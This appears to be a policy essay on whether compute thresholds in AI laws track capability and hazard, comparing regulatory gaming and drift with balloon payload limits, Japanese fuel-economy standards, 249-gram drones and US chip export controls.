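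Part of the curve's shape could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the whole pattern is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Even a temporary burst is a problem for regulators who review their rules only every year or two, because one year at the 2026 rate lowers OpenAI's loss as much as seven years at the old rate.

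### When loss and capability come apart

In the second link of the chain, capability has never risen smoothly as prediction error falls. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of these tasks even larger models improved again. They also describe sudden jumps in capability, some of which come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% (0.8^10) to 60% (0.95^10), and someone who sees only the final scores will think it has suddenly learned a new skill.

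Reasoning training has weakened the link between loss and capability much further. In this kind of post-training, the model works through problems step by step, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts it to favour the kinds of reasoning that lead to good results. The model can then solve much harder problems without predicting ordinary text any better.

In 2025 Epoch AI, with a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The extra training for o1-high likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI judged that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the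 extra training, because o1-high also spent longer on each answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because Epoch AI could compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to Pachocki's proposal on these grounds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the objection. Its capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

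| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A compute threshold might well have done the same, since GPT-4.5 was a larger model. The gap is smaller among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

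Radar Digital notes that the test settings differed between models, so differences of a few points may mean little, but a gap of 22 points is harder to dismiss. The frontier on the original index has risen by 16.6 points a year, so if Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, the gap equals more than a year of progress.

In a larger comparison, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much improvement in capability is not reflected in a model's loss. He studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each underlying model on fresh text and fitted a formula that predicts capability from loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that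 pace (95% range 35% to 75%) remained with loss held constant.

Ivanov got much the same result with web text, code and other material, which partly answers a criticism that OpenAI had measured loss only on code. It is uncertain whether the 52% applies to the leading companies' private models. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is still very informative, although it misses about half of the improvement over time.

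At the leading companies, loss and capabilities have each improved faster without a matching change in the other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures showed no change. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces this to OpenAI's models and finds a similar doubling at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was almost flat while its models' capabilities were improving faster. In 2026 its loss fell much faster, but capability measures didn't accelerate to match.

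On 5 December, METR wrote that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the second mismatch, where the loss trend broke but the capability indices did not. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that this is a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

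Compute thresholds count a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pretraining, though the two can have very different effects. This may become less of a problem as companies use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth as much compute as pretraining would catch up in four to seven months. Such growth can't last, because it would soon require more chips than are available. But once reasoning training uses a large share of the compute, it will at least add noticeably to the total under a law that counts post-training.

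### Compute used after training

Training compute covers only the computation done before anyone uses a model, but a model can also do better by computing more when it answers. Writing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, so the trillion-parameter model from the first example would use about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it works through 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses about a hundred times as much. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in both cases.

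This *inference compute*, the computation a model performs in use, can make a large difference on hard problems. A user can also run many attempts and keep the best one. The trillion-parameter model would have to write 60 trillion tokens before using it took as many operations as training it, so adding a single user's inference compute to the training total would hardly change that total, even if the extra compute greatly changed the user's results.

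Tools also make a model more capable without adding training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects a Claude model to files, databases and other software to do programming work. Epoch AI also found that o3 performed significantly better with tools.

A model's capability depends partly on its user. One person might ask it a single question, while another might give it better tools and a thousand attempts. Training compute doesn't measure this difference, just as the balloon rule ignores the speed of an aircraft that hits the balloon. But aircraft speeds have stayed within a fairly narrow range for decades, while reasoning models made it normal within about two years to spend far more compute on an answer.

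Inference compute costs money, which limits how many people can use a lot of it. This limit does little to stop a well-funded attacker, and it weakens as prices fall.

### Harm from models below the thresholds

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would leave its danger uncertain. Heim and Koessler say other factors include whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Greater capability can even reduce some risks, because the model makes fewer mistakes and can be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler found no data showing whether capability adds more risk than it removes.

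Cyberattacks are the most useful place to look for harm from cheaper models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used existing methods, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

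These attacks show that people can do harm without the most expensive models. They don't establish that the models were trained with less than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The account includes no training compute figures, and "cheap" describes the price of using a model. Some of the resold access may have been to models well above both thresholds.

The attacks are also less severe than the disasters that frontier AI laws mainly address. Many small attacks could do more total harm than one such disaster, even if none met the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. As with balloons, the total harm depends on the number of events as well as the harm from each, so a cheap model that thousands of attackers can run may do more damage than a stronger one whose developer screens its users.

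McCandlish gave a more direct example, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP had not covered the incident, but its report doesn't describe what happened. The example is better evidence of a gap in legal coverage than of how much harm a model below the threshold can do.

So far, the argument that compute thresholds miss dangerous models is based mostly on what models can do. Developers have built models near the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, and these could presumably do much of what lawmakers fear from larger ones. There is much less evidence that any of them has caused harm on that scale. This is somewhat reassuring about existing models and their safeguards, but the most capable of them have been available for less than a year.

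### Whether a lower number would be enough

Epoch AI still sees a use for compute in identifying which models deserve scrutiny, partly because the developers who spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the most capable models. This requires only that compute rank models roughly correctly, which it could do even as developers get more capability from each operation. But McCandlish's disclosure shows that a threshold meant to mark the frontier can be too high to include much of it, even if more compute still produces a better model at any one company.

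A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of those models. But if efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut offsets only 2.1 years of progress, and the 10^26 threshold is already three years old. The lower threshold would also cover many older models that are now far behind the frontier.

Epoch AI notes that regulators could deal with drift from better pretraining alone by updating the threshold from time to time. But the mix of training methods is also changing, and no single number can correct for that. Suppose two developers each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP. One uses all of it for pretraining, and the other uses a sixth for reasoning training, about the same share as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although the second would probably be far better at mathematics.

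## When getting under a threshold counts as gaming

A developer can end up below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in several ways. It can comply by training a smaller, weaker model than it had planned, which reduces both the hazard and the proxy for it, the number of operations the law counts. It can game the threshold by rearranging its work so that the law counts fewer operations, while the model stays as capable and the hazard doesn't fall. Or it can get there through drift, by ignoring the law and using the more efficient training methods that its whole industry has adopted since 2023. Drift weakens a rule without anyone trying to get around it.

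Compliance, drift and gaming may all produce the same compute figure, but compliance needs no remedy, and the remedies for drift and gaming differ. A legislature can address some kinds of drift by updating the threshold. This does less against gaming, because a developer that can rearrange its work to fit under one threshold may be able to do the same for a lower one, so the legislature would have to change what the threshold measures.

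Gaming a rule also differs from cheating, because someone who games a rule still complies with its wording. An operator who reports a seven-pound package as six pounds is cheating, since that breaks the balloon rule.

### The cheapest-path test

Motives are hard to prove, so it helps to look at the rule first. Anyone who wants to escape a threshold will look for the way under it that sacrifices the least money and usefulness. The test is whether taking that route also lowers the hazard. If it does, people who only want to save money will make things safer; otherwise, the rule rewards them for changing something irrelevant.

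A hazard depends on the proxy that the rule measures and on everything the rule leaves out, such as a payload's stiffness or its time among aircraft. When an operator moves from above the threshold to at or below it, the move is compliance if the hazard clearly falls, and gaming if the hazard stays about the same. Gaming is possible when the operator can lower the proxy and adjust the unmeasured factors so that the hazard doesn't change. It is worthwhile when these changes cost less than the duties they avoid.

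The density limit for balloons fails the test. A five-pound steel bar with an end of two square inches has an areal density of 40 ounces per square inch, and the limit is three. Reshaping the steel would not fix this, because a solid five-pound block can meet the limit only if it is no denser than water. But the operator could put the bar in a cardboard box measuring 10 by 6 by 5 inches. The smallest face would be 30 square inches, the areal density would be 2.7, and the balloon would be exempt. In a collision the cardboard would crumple and the bar would hit about as hard as before. Thick foam around the bar would soften the impact somewhat, but the regulation doesn't require it.

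Getting under the limit on the strength of the payload line doesn't count as gaming, because the cheapest way to do it serves the limit's purpose. An operator can tie in a weak link that separates at 50 pounds, which costs almost nothing and lets a payload snagged on an aircraft come away. The Nationwide Eclipse Ballooning Project, a student programme based at Montana State University, describes a local group that uses a 40-pound line for this purpose.

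### Goodhart's law

The name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them to control events. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

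David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2018. Three can operate without an opponent, for instance when a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated, or when the correlation breaks down at extreme values. The fourth is *adversarial* Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. This description fits a company avoiding a safety rule but not drift, because in drift nobody is responding to the rule.

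El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing too hard on the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form becomes more likely if very large gaps are fairly common. Their mathematics concerns optimising a measure rather than getting under a limit, but the distinction is useful here too. The cardboard box does nothing for safety but isn't harmful, while some other responses to thresholds do harm.

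### Ways to make a balloon exempt

The table applies the test to changes a balloon operator might make. Packages over four pounds are assumed to be bulky enough to meet the density limit unless the table describes them as dense.

| Change | Effect on the hazard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a 7 lb package with a 6 lb one | 14% less energy in a collision | Compliance |
| Trim a dense 4.2 lb package to 3.9 lb | 7% less energy | Compliance, but very little of it |
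| Put a dense 5 lb package in a larger, mostly empty box | Almost none | Gaming |
| Cut a dense 5 lb package into two of 2.5 lb | Less energy per package, but two dense objects | Unclear |
| Divide a bulky 10 lb package into two of 5 lb | Half the energy per package, up to twice the chance of a hit | Unclear |
| Fly two balloons with 11 lb each instead of one with 22 lb | Half the energy per balloon, twice the chance of a hit, fewer required precautions | Probably gaming |

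The trimmed package shows a general weakness of thresholds. The operator lowered the hazard by about as much as the weight, so the change isn't a trick. But that 7% reduction removed all the duties in subpart D, even though the package is still far more concentrated than many that the rule regulates.

Dividing a package is harder to judge. At an airliner's cruising speed a 10-pound package carries about 132 kilojoules (kJ) and a five-pound one carries 66. Suppose an aircraft has a chance p of hitting any given package, and the two halves hang far enough apart that it would hit only one of them. If harm is proportional to energy, the expected harm is p × 132 before the division and 2p × 66 after it, which is the same. But harm may not be proportional to energy:

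- If a part of the aircraft can withstand 66 kJ but not 132, dividing the package removes the danger to that part.
- If 66 kJ is already enough to break it, dividing the package doubles the chance that it breaks.

Dividing a balloon's payload into separate packages probably doesn't protect a windshield, since the bird in the standard test carries only about 29 kJ. It may help for stronger parts of an aircraft. The effect also depends on the length of line between the packages, which the regulation doesn't specify. Two boxes that touch would probably hit together, so dividing the payload between them would achieve nothing.

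Operators openly divide payloads. Rocketman, a company that sells balloon equipment, correctly tells customers in *Laws of Flying a Weather Balloon* that they may fly up to 12 pounds but must divide it into packages of no more than six. The limits that the agency proposed in 1962 allowed a heavier payload if it came in two or more packages, so the drafters meant to let operators divide loads. An operator can therefore follow the rule as intended without reducing the hazard.

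Rocketman's summary also makes the rule stricter than it is. The company tells customers to keep every package within three ounces per square inch, but the regulation applies that limit only to packages that weigh more than four pounds. A customer who followed the summary couldn't fly the bare 3.9-pound steel bar that the regulation exempts.

An even easier method is to change what counts toward the limit. *FAR 101 Rules*, one balloonist's commentary on the regulation, reports that some people exclude the transmitter and the device that cuts the payload loose because they consider them part of the "flight system". The commentator does count the trackers, but finds "package" poorly defined and sees nothing to stop someone from putting one package inside another. Relabeling a pound of electronics changes neither the balloon nor the hazard. It would be pure gaming if the FAA accepted the reading,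 and otherwise a violation.

The rule combines the weight of packages on one balloon but not across balloons. A sample launch notice from the Nationwide Eclipse Ballooning Project shows what a divided flight could look like. In July 2022 a Montana team planned to launch two balloons in the same 90-minute window and on the same track, each with 11 pounds of payload and no transponder. A single balloon carrying all 22 pounds would have been subject to subpart D.

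Nothing suggests that the team was avoiding the rule. It notified the FAA and promised controllers a report at nine points in the flight, from launch to touchdown. Other groups do the same. The ballooning group EOSS explains in *FAA Liaison*, a 2004 reply to a question about heavy payloads, that it can't steer its balloons away from aircraft, so it can reduce the risk only by telling controllers where they are. With such notice, two balloons may be no worse than one regulated balloon, but without it, aircraft would have twice as many objects to hit and controllers would have less information about them.

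### Why nobody knows how common this is

The FAA's 2025 committee describes no case of an operator dividing a payload or adding a balloon to escape regulation. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the FAA keeps no statistics on balloon flights and requires only operators of regulated balloons to file launch notices stating the payload's weight. If hundreds of operators flew packages of 5.9 pounds, the agency would have no record of them.

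Some operators seem to plan around the limits. *FAR Part 101 Decoded for High Altitude Balloons*, a hobbyist guide, presents them as a checklist for people who want an exempt launch. The eclipse project told its teams that it would not seek waivers for heavier payloads. The committee mentions that school programmes occasionally fly larger payloads, "but still under four pounds". Any of these operators may simply be choosing a small payload, which complies with the rules and is cheaper to fly.

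WindBorne's long flights are a case of drift rather than gaming. Its balloons weigh 2.4 pounds, far below the lowest weight limit, and a company that only wanted to stay exempt would have had no reason to make them that light.

The committee's proposal for launch notices from exempt balloons would help settle the matter. If the FAA asked for the same details it requires from regulated operators, it would learn the weight of every payload. A cluster of packages just below four or six pounds would show that operators were responding to the limits, but not whether they had made their payloads lighter or only divided them.

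### Notches and the transponder proposal

People have more reason to look for a way under a threshold when crossing it brings a larger burden. Crossing the balloon limits would bring a larger burden if the FAA required transponders on all regulated balloons, as the committee proposed.

A transponder system costs $4,500 to $7,000, and the committee doesn't expect that to fall significantly. The system also adds five to eight pounds, including the antenna, cables, brackets and power supply. Operators have to test the equipment themselves because manufacturers don't certify it for the heights and conditions of high-altitude balloon flights.

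The extra weight adds less than 1% to a 1,000-pound payload but 82% to 131% to a 6.1-pound one, bringing the smaller payload to between 11.1 and 14.1 pounds. If harm is proportional to energy, the transponder must prevent 45% to 57% of collisions to make up for its own weight. It may well prevent more, because it lets controllers see the balloon and sets off collision alarms in suitably equipped aircraft. Many operators of regulated balloons already use one voluntarily.

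The same calculation supports the committee's advice against transponders on radiosondes. The added weight would raise the energy of a collision with a cruising airliner from about 3 kJ to at least 66 kJ, so the transponder would have to prevent more than 95% of collisions to keep the expected harm from increasing. The larger batteries would also probably require the National Weather Service to recover at least 73,000 payloads a year, which it doesn't do now.

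Adding a transponder can make an exempt balloon regulated, because the transponder's weight counts as part of the payload. A balloon with a three-pound package, for example, would lose its exemption if the operator put a five-pound transponder in the same box. This would raise the proxy while probably lowering the chance of a collision. The operator could keep the exemption by hanging the transponder separately in a large enough box, but a rule about collisions shouldn't make that necessary.

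Some invented figures show how a notch changes behaviour. Suppose a researcher values each extra pound of instruments at $500, and the cheapest transponder is the only cost of being regulated. The researcher would like to fly a single package of W pounds. Cutting it to six pounds loses

$500 × (W − 6),

and this is less than $4,500 for any W below 15. Researchers who would otherwise have flown anything from just over six to almost 15 pounds would therefore do better to stop at six. With a transponder at $7,000, the range extends to 20 pounds.

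If researchers all gave up instruments, the notch would lead to lighter payloads and fewer heavy collisions, but much research would be lost. A researcher with a 10-pound payload can instead split it between two boxes for a few dollars and still fly all of it. Above 12 pounds, a second balloon becomes attractive because a recreational kit costs $400 to $700 without the gas, roughly a tenth of the price of a transponder. A larger notch makes more people willing to use these workarounds.

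### Japan's heavier cars

The best-measured example of gaming comes from cars. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) studied Japan's fuel-economy standards, which became easier in steps as cars got heavier. Under the older of two schedules, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kilograms, but only 10.5 for one at 1,520. Manufacturers had to meet the targets on average across the cars they sold.

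A manufacturer could therefore comply by improving an engine or by making a car slightly heavier. If manufacturers added weight to comply, the number of models should jump at each step. Ito and Sallee counted every new model sold from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 a year, in weight bands of 10 kilograms. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the steps, and used it to estimate how many models would have been in those bands without the rule. They then adjusted the curve to reflect that the extra models at each step had come from the lighter bands just below it.

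The excess was large at most steps, as these results from the older schedule show.

| Step | Target below and above, km per litre | Models at the step, compared with the estimate | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

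Manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The weight gain is a cautious estimate because the method assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

Many things besides regulation could produce a cluster of cars at one weight, such as a popular engine or a shared chassis. The strongest evidence against these explanations is that when the government introduced a new schedule in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps.

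This was gaming, and it did more than leave the hazard unchanged. A heavier car burns more fuel, which is what the standard was supposed to reduce, and does more harm to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee made a rough estimate of the second effect. They took a published figure for the extra risk of a fatal accident, 0.09 percentage points for each additional 1,000 pounds, and valued a life at $9.3 million. For 110 kilograms, or about 242 pounds, the expected loss is

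0.242 × 0.0009 × $9.3 million ≈ $2,026 per car.

People in Japan bought about five million new cars a year. If manufacturers had made a tenth of them heavier, the loss over the lifetime of each year's cars was about $1 billion and roughly 100 additional deaths. This estimate assumes that the heavier models' share of sales matched their share of all models, so it would be wrong if they sold unusually well or badly. Making the cars heavier is still a clear case of what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

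Unlike the US balloon limits, the Japanese rule used weight to estimate how hard it would be for each car to meet the fuel target, and it set looser targets for heavier cars. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that researchers found this more efficient than one fixed target for every car, but twice as costly as a fixed target with credit trading between manufacturers.

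California's revenue test for AI developers has a similar purpose, but getting under it means giving up sales. A carmaker can add 110 kilograms to a car and still sell it, while a developer with $600 million in revenue would have to give up $100 million to escape the upper tier of SB 53. That would normally cost much more than complying. Cutting revenue would do little to make the developer's model safer, but few companies are likely to do it.

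Evidence from other size limits is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite two studies. Sneeringer and Key found signs that livestock farms had shrunk to stay under a limit in federal regulation. Becker and Henderson found no evidence that firms had stayed small to qualify for the US Clean Air Act's exemption. The firms had instead located in counties where the restrictions didn't apply, which may have been cheaper.

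The method that exposed the Japanese carmakers would be hard to use on AI developers because it requires many products with known measurements on both sides of a threshold. Only a few dozen models are near 10^26 FLOP, and their developers mostly keep the compute figures secret.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighs 249 grams. In the United States and several other countries, owners of recreational drones had to register any that weighed 250 grams or more. Murison (2019), in *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It*, wrote that DJI had "very deliberately" designed it to fit below the limit. DJI's own article, *Why Did DJI Create a 249-Gram Drone?*, says that regulators considered drones under 250 grams the safest and adds, "we took that as a challenge".

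Japan's limit was 200 grams, and DJI sold a 199-gram version there. iFixit's *DJI Mavic Mini* attributes the difference to a battery 50 grams lighter. The same drone thus came in two weights, each one gram below a legal limit, which is enough to show without statistical analysis that the thresholds shaped the design.

It doesn't follow that DJI gamed them. The 250-gram figure, unlike the balloon limits, has a known origin. DJI's article traces it to a committee that advised the FAA in 2015 on which drones their owners should register. The committee was mainly concerned with injuries to people, and it worked from the energy of a falling drone. A falling object speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its energy is then

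E = m² × g ÷ (ρ × C × A),

where m is its mass, g the acceleration of gravity, ρ the density of the air, C a number for how strongly its shape resists the air, and A the area it presents to the air below. For drones of the same size and shape, the energy rises with the *square* of the mass. A 500-gram drone would land with four times the energy of a 249-gram one. The Japanese version would land with about 36% less than the standard Mavic Mini.

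The easiest way to get under this limit is to remove mass, which makes a falling drone less dangerous. DC Rainmaker (2019) notes that the Japanese version got its lower weight from a smaller battery, so it presumably also had shorter flights. For injuries from falling drones, then, the 249-gram design counts as compliance, even though DJI chose the weight because of the rule. When a limit tracks the hazard, regulators should want companies to design products to fit it.

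The effect on total harm is less certain. DJI argues that anyone who flies a Mini instead of a heavier drone is flying more safely. That is true of people who would otherwise have bought a heavier drone, but an exempt drone may also attract people who would not have flown at all, which would add flights. DJI also has a commercial interest in the question, and in 2017 it argued that regulators should put drones of up to 2.2 kilograms in the lowest-risk group.

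Weight is a much worse proxy for misuse. The standard Mavic Mini could fly for 30 minutes, record high-resolution video and travel about four kilometres. Someone could use it to spy on a neighbour or disturb an airport about as easily as a slightly heavier model. US rules exempt recreational drones under 250 grams from registration and from Remote ID, a system that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, so a careless or malicious owner is also harder to trace. A manufacturer that removes a few grams but keeps the camera and the range can get a drone under the threshold while barely reducing these risks. In its article, DJI acknowledges that accountability matters for a drone of any size, especially one as capable as the Mini, and describes software meant to keep its drones away from sensitive places.

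Part of the problem is that the 2015 committee proposed the number as a threshold for registration, but other countries then adopted it for many other rules, including in some places whether a drone may fly over people. A proxy that is hard to game for the hazard its designers had in mind can be easy to game for another hazard that legislators later use it to regulate.

A product designed to be one gram below a limit also has little room for error. When DJI introduced the Mini 5 Pro in September 2025, it admitted for the first time in the series that a drone might not stay under 250 grams, according to DroneDJ (2025). DroneXL's *Best Drones Under 250 Grams*, updated in August 2026, still ranks it best in its class but recommends the older Mini 4 Pro to buyers who want to be sure of the exemption. A drone that is three grams too heavy would hit the ground with only about 2% more energy, but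 a recreational owner in the United States would have to register it.

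## Chip export controls as a case of a gamed density rule

DJI got under the drone limit by removing weight, which was what the regulators cared about. In 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got under a US export limit by slowing one feature of its chips without reducing their processing power. The government replaced the limit with one that closely resembles the balloon rule, though nothing suggests that officials based it on that rule. A chip now needs an export licence if it exceeds a high limit on total performance, or if it exceeds both a lower performance limit and a density limit.

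These controls apply to hardware, whereas the AI laws in Europe and the US states apply to trained models and their developers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the hazard as China's use of advanced computing for military planning, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and surveillance. The bureau can't tell from a chip what its buyer will compute, so it uses the chip's speed as a proxy.

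### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's response

The first version was an all-of rule. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved
- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

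The bureau presumed that it would refuse most licence applications, so meeting both conditions nearly amounted to a ban.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both thresholds. Nvidia then made versions of the two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with the same processing power but slower links.

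| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in gigabytes per second (limit 600) | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by missing whichever one was easier to miss.

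Link speed does matter for training. A large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, and slower links make them wait. To take invented figures, suppose a group of H100s spends 10% of a training run exchanging data and the rest computing. Cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 makes the exchanges take 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes

0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125

times as long, an increase of about an eighth. If Nvidia had instead cut the processing score to just below 4,800, the same run would have taken about three times as long.

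The Bureau of Industry and Security itself wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia was gaming the rule by the cheapest-path test, since it had lowered the proxy and the hazard had barely changed. This was legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its explainer on the revised rule.

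### Adding density

The bureau revised the rule in October 2023, a year after the first version. It dropped link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule because both scored over 4,800. It also added a density limit to block a workaround that Nvidia had not yet tried, in which buyers who couldn't get powerful chips might combine a larger number of smaller ones. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, describes the new limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

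The revised rule uses two measures. The first, *total processing performance*, is nearly the same as the old processing score:

total processing performance = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's top speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula doubles M because manufacturers count each step as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several lengths, its highest score counts.

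The second measure is

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area,

with the area in square millimetres. The area includes only the pieces of silicon that do the processing, and only those made with fairly modern methods. CSET explains that separate stacks of memory don't count, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by packing more memory beside the processor.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 thresholds create three groups.

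| Total processing performance | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Anything lower | | No licence under this rule |

Advance notice gives the government 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a full licence.

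The A800 scores 4,992, so it needs a licence whatever its density. Its processor covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04, which is also over the density limit.

Density determines how weaker chips are controlled. A hypothetical chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a score of 3,200. If it occupies 500 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 6.4 and it needs a licence. Enlarging it to 600 square millimetres lowers the density to 5.3, and the seller then only has to give notice. To avoid the notice requirement as well, the designer would need more than 2,000 square millimetres, well over twice the area that chipmakers can normally print as a single piece.

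The density limit can still catch a chip that has been divided, because dividing it doesn't change its density. If a designer cuts the A100 into three equal chips, each scores 1,664, well under 4,800, but each also has a third of the area, so the density is still 6.04 and each needs a licence. If the designer cuts it into four, each scores 1,248, and none needs a licence because that is below the 1,600 minimum, but the buyer then has to connect and house four times as many chips.

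According to CSET, density also helps separate new chips from old ones, because modern designs do more in less space. The government probably wanted to lower the performance limit to 1,600 to reach weaker data-centre chips, but that change alone would also have caught discontinued chips and gaming chips. The data-centre condition helps exclude the gaming chips. Under the 2023 rule, a chip made only for gaming never needs a full licence, and its seller has to give notice only if it scores 4,800 or more.

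### The two density rules side by side

| | US balloon rule | 2023 chip rule, full licence |
|---|---|---|
| High limit | Package over 6 lb | Performance of 4,800 or more |
| Lower limit with density | Over 4 lb and over 3 oz per sq in | 1,600 or more, and 5.92 or more per sq mm |
| Density formula | Weight ÷ area of smallest face | Performance ÷ area of processing silicon |
| Parts added together | Packages on one balloon, with a limit of 12 lb | Chips on one circuit board |
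| Age of the limits | Unchanged since 1964 | Replaced a rule that was a year old |

Both rules apply when any item on a list is met, and in both lists an item can require several conditions to be met together. Both also ignore density below a minimum size, so a 3.9-pound steel bar is exempt from the balloon rule's density limit, and a chip that scores 1,599 can be as dense as its designer likes.

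CSET explains that the limits apply to the combined total for a circuit board. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid them by mounting several small chips on one board. But a buyer can put the same chips on separate boards in the same data centre, much as a balloonist can divide a payload between two balloons.

The balloon and chip rules differ in how density relates to harm. A dense payload concentrates its impact on a smaller part of an aircraft. Two chips with the same performance do the same work, even if one is half the size. The smaller chip is probably newer and uses less energy, which makes training cheaper, but its size doesn't make the resulting model more dangerous. The bureau added a density limit mainly because a limit on performance alone would have been easy to avoid.

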